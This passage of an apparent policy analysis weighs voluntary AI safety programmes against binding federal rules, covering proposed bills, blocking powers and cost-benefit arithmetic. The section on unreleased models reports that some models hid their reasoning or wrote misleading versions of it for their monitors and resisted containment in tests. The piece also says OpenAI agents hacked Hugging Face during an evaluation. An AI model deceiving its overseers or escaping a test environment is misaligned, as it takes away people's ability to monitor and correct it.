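Some people reject expected values when nobody can estimate a risk's probability. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts "a large margin of safety" for potentially catastrophic risks of this kind, and would then seek the cheapest way to achieve it. This approach could support a rule that fails the break-even test. But it doesn't determine how large the margin should be, and a mandate that diverts safety staff or helps attackers could reduce safety.

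The formula also becomes less useful as the loss grows. Multiplying $13.2 million by about 340 million Americans values human extinction at roughly $4.5 quadrillion, even without counting people abroad or in later generations. A $1 billion rule would then have to cut the annual probability by only 1 in 4.5 million. Almost any measure with some effect would pass, so the choice would depend on which one reduces the risk most, but the effectiveness figures are guesses. The value of a statistical life is derived from small risks to individuals, and there is little reason to think it measures the loss of everyone at once.

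The burden of proof may decide the ranking if the evidence cannot. The 2003 circular, as Dudley quotes it, requires especially strong proof for mandatory uniform quality standards if voluntary standards or information about the hazard could deal with the problem adequately. That favours the programmes when the numbers are close. But informing buyers does little to protect other people who would die in a catastrophe, so the presumption may not apply to a frontier AI rule. Dudley stresses that the analysis informs a decision but does not determine it. Officials must still weigh the law, what is practical, and whether it is fair for a few companies to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

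## When would a binding rule do better, and when worse?

People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about a binding rule because they make different predictions about how companies and officials will behave. Supporters of voluntary programmes expect a rule to come too early and require the wrong things, while supporters of a mandate expect companies to drop costly precautions unless their rivals have to take them too.

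### The case for staying voluntary

The Trump administration mostly argues that binding rules would slow AI development. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and fear of losing ground to China led the president to call off the first planned signing of the pre-release access order. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that when large companies ask for safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. Unlike a start-up, a large developer can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales.

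*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that technical limits and scarce government expertise could undermine mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A licensing office, for example, would need a defensible definition of a safe model. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and someone would have to turn that phrase into a test.

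OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The paper says the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating the prerequisites. If Congress enacted every step at once, companies would have to undergo audits before anyone had settled what the auditors should check.

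Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few companies and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as in software security. But they support gathering evidence through incident reporting, so their argument is only against some mandates.

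Mistakes in a statute can last for decades. In 1986, when few people left emails on a server for more than 180 days, Congress let investigators obtain emails older than that without a warrant. The House voted 419–0 in 2016 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill. An AI law that named a testing method or a computing threshold could become outdated much faster.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, agree that early choices are hard to undo, but argue that choices companies make while unregulated also become entrenched. They recommend that legislators provide ways to update a threshold or replace the measure behind it, which would address much of the problem without delaying regulation.

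Cooperation may also produce information that compulsion cannot. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to a reporting system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. No inspector could demand a record of a near miss that the pilot never wrote down, or of an AI engineer's unwritten unease about a model's behaviour. But pilots report partly to avoid a penalty, so aviation is better evidence for adding protected reporting to a mandate than for doing without a mandate.

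### The case for a mandate

On November 19, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". Maloy argued more modestly that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before people use their systems widely.

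The economic case for a binding rule is that a developer that takes costly precautions when its rivals don't will lose ground to them, as Anthropic said when it dropped its promise to pause. A rule that binds every domestic developer removes that disadvantage at home. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff applies this reasoning to independent monitors inside AI companies. He welcomes the idea but wants legislation to require monitors at every company. He compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

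Voluntary programmes can also miss the developers that most need them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups made a related point in a September letter to Senate leaders, writing that recent voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). They asked that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

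Some of the companies also want rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Vance's suspicion is still a useful check, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a version that suits it. The bill Anthropic has been circulating would override some state laws and set a high bar for blocking a model.

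*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle already legally obliges governments to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be irreversible. The argument would be strong if courts accepted it, but lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and Circular A-4 imposes no such duty on American agencies.

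The cases for and against binding rules are strongest for different duties. Immature science is a serious objection to a compulsory pass-or-fail test for bioweapons risk, but a weak one to requiring companies to report break-ins or protect model weights. Competition between companies is a much stronger reason to mandate expensive precautions, such as a long delay, than to mandate a reporting form. So companies are least likely to accept voluntarily some of the measures that the government is least ready to specify, such as a limit on how capable a model may become.

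### Who is outside today's programmes?

No single voluntary programme includes all the leading American developers.

| Developer | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House Accord | Could a US rule reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | None announced by May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced by May 2026 | No | Yes |
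| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | Mainly through American companies that host its models |

A mandate would easily close the American gaps. It could also cover American developers of open-weight models, which the White House chose to leave out of its pre-release framework. The government could include those developers without a mandate by inviting them to join.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models that fail a safety test, and WilmerHale expects lawmakers to look more closely at the hosting of Chinese open-weight models. Such a rule would mainly reduce ordinary commercial use, such as by a hospital that rents a model from an American cloud provider. It would do little to stop deliberate misuse by a criminal group that had already downloaded the weights or rented computers abroad.

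Public testing of open-weight models and defensive research have an advantage here, because neither depends on a foreign developer's cooperation.

A domestic rule could even raise the risk from foreign models by pushing customers towards them. Suppose American developers account for 60 percent of the risk and foreign ones for 40 percent. A rule that removed 20 percent of the American risk would cut the total by 12 percentage points. The benefit would disappear if foreign developers gained enough business to increase the risk from their models by 30 percent, from 40 points to 52. Reporting duties seem unlikely to cause an increase that large, but it is more plausible for a rule that held back American models for many months. Supporters of a long delay need an agreement with China, or at least some reason to expect Chinese developers to slow down too.

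### Models that never reach the public

Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

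Supporters and opponents of binding rules can both use the Axios story. The companies held back valuable products although no federal law required them to, which counts in favour of voluntary restraint. But they kept the models, and employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how widely employees share these fears.

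Executive Order 14409 would not cover a model that its developer keeps in-house, because the order's access period depends on a release to trusted partners. A binding rule written the same way would have the same gap and would give developers an incentive to exploit it. A developer facing a costly wait before release could immediately use its newest model for its own research and sell the public a weaker one.

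Some voluntary measures do better than a release-based rule. The White House Accord covers monitoring during training, and the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can examine more than finished products. But the companies decide how much access the evaluators get. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

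California already has a modest binding rule. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The rule gives the state some information about these models but no power to stop a company from using them.

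The SAFE AI Act would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. CAISI could also require developers to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

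Even a rule requiring tests before internal deployment could act too late, since the OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. To prevent such accidents, a rule would have to cover the security of the testing environment and require prompt reports of anything that escaped from it.

### Who can stop a release after a failed test?

Under all six voluntary options, the developer makes the final decision. CAISI can warn it, a purchasing agency can refuse to buy the model, a certifier can withhold a certificate, and a board committee can object if the company lets it. Officials can also ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, but they can impose one only through a legal command, such as the export controls on Anthropic.

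Several proposals would let the government stop models. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this only for a foreseeable and imminent risk that is above a set size and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make it unlawful to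 deploy an advanced system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | Under what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
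| FRONTIER Act, revised | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | It has not approved the release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The law itself bars deployment | The developer has not complied with the evaluation programme |

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a "duty of care" on developers, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

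Licensing and a blocking power differ most when a test gives an unclear result. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system, the developer waits until the regulator is satisfied, while under a blocking power the developer can go ahead unless the government can justify stopping it. Unclear results are common in AI testing, so the choice between the two systems could matter more than the size of the fines.

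Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are truly dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If each flagged model had to wait 30 days, at the earlier figure of $150 million per delay, the needless delays would cost about $1.5 billion, or roughly $820 million for every dangerous model caught. The policy would be worth having if catching a dangerous model prevented more harm than that. A test with fewer false alarms would make the power to delay models much cheaper to use, which is a good reason to fund research on better tests before granting that power or at the same time.

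Anthropic's draft would avoid most false alarms but could miss slow-moving dangers. A model that gave a terrorist partial help with a pathogen might not pose an "imminent" risk until it was too late to act. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, not of first noticing the danger. Developers could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems possible if the new threshold restricted powers that officials already use, such as export controls.

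Officials could use an emergency power after an actual break-in without first agreeing on how to predict one, as a release test would require. The power would not help with a model whose weights were already public.

### Combining a programme with a rule

The government could require developers to provide information before it requires them to achieve particular safety results. Bommasani and colleagues call this "evidence-generating policy", and several bills include it. A House bill introduced in June would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, combined incident reports with model cards, risk frameworks and independent audits, and set duties according to the developer's size. He said it would protect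 Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Public testers could then use the reports to design better tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave federal testing a central role in the principles she released in October. The Obernolte–Trahan draft paired new duties with more money for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would need to appropriate that money before the testing duties began.

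Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. It is easier to defend for tests that nobody has finished designing. CAISI could spend those months giving the same models to several independent teams and comparing their verdicts. Congress has much less reason to delay incident reporting, and could make that requirement take effect within weeks.

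Another combination is a rule that takes effect only if companies leave the voluntary programme. Suppose leaving would save a developer $20 million a year, and the rule would cost it $167 million, its share of the earlier example's $1 billion. If its own departure triggered the rule, it would lose $147 million by leaving, so it would stay. If the rule took effect only after three departures, the first two developers could leave without triggering it.

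A rule that applied to everyone after one departure would also punish the companies that had stayed. Applying it only to companies that leave or never join would be fairer. Legally, that would be a binding rule that companies could comply with by taking part in the programme, and an agency would have to analyse it as one. The trigger for the rule should depend on how much risk the programme still covers, because losing one developer with weak safeguards could matter more than losing several careful ones.

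The Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar with chemicals. In 1998 it asked manufacturers to supply basic safety data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals, and said it could order tests on any that nobody volunteered to cover. Companies volunteered for more than 2,200. But the agency didn't issue its first testing rule for the rest until 2006, and that rule covered only 17 chemicals, partly because the statute required the agency to make findings about each chemical first. The threat of a rule helped to recruit companies, but the agency was far too slow to act on it. A conditional AI rule would need to be complete, with its legal findings made and its testers funded, before anyone left the programme.

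### When a voluntary programme delays a rule

Voluntary programmes can also give governments a reason to put off legislation. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission warned that it would propose a law if they failed. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. The European Union then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry met it two years early in official tests. Emissions in real driving fell less, because the official tests became steadily less realistic. The binding limit worked better than the promise, but it also rewarded companies for doing well on a flawed test, and an AI rule could easily do the same.

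*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces Britain's long delay in passing a frontier AI law to a 2016 parliamentary report that recommended further study before any regulation. In 2022 the government told regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and in 2023 it created its AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks. The government that took office in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced models, but had not done so when the paper was written in 2025. The paper recommends a flexible regulator that works from broad principles. The institute's testing has been valuable, but it did not lead quickly to legislation, and nobody knows whether Parliament would have acted sooner without it.

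The American evidence is mixed. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft two days after Trump signed the voluntary access order, so the order did not stop them from proposing mandates. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have become stricter since then.

A weak mandate can cause delay as well. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Illinois legislators had just passed their own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal law that replaced stronger state laws with little more than reporting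 requirements could leave people less protected than no federal law. None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

President Trump could still veto any of them. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so a bill would also need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December. So, whatever the merits of a mandate, voluntary programmes may be most of what the federal government has for the next two years.

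### What should change each side's mind?

People who prefer voluntary programmes should move towards a mandate if they see any of the following:

- A signatory of the Accord misses the December 31 deadline for hiring an outside auditor, and nothing happens to it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding", so this is an early test of whether pressure is enough.
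- A developer releases a model, or puts it to work internally, over a written warning from its own evaluator.
- The public learns about a serious incident from a victim or a leak months after the developer knew of it.
- A developer with one of the strongest models refuses to let anyone outside the company test it.

The most telling of these cases would be a company releasing a model despite a written warning, because it would mean that testing had worked and the company had ignored the results. Evaluators can reveal such a case only if they are free to publish their findings.

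People who prefer a mandate should narrow it or wait in three cases. If several competent teams test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, the government should not yet make that test a condition of release. If foreign open-weight models trail the best American ones by only a few weeks, a long domestic delay will add little safety. And if developers repeatedly hold back profitable models after bad findings, and outsiders can check the evidence, a mandate would add less. The Axios report may describe the start of such a pattern, but it relies on anonymous accounts of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot check.

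California's experience with SB 53 can help settle the disagreement about information. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats the state's choices in carrying out the law as important well beyond California. If companies covered by the law start telling outside evaluators and federal testers less than they did before, that will lend some support to the fear that legal requirements discourage voluntary cooperation. If they report more incidents to the state and keep sharing as much with evaluators and testers, Congress can require reporting with much less worry about losing what companies now share voluntarily.
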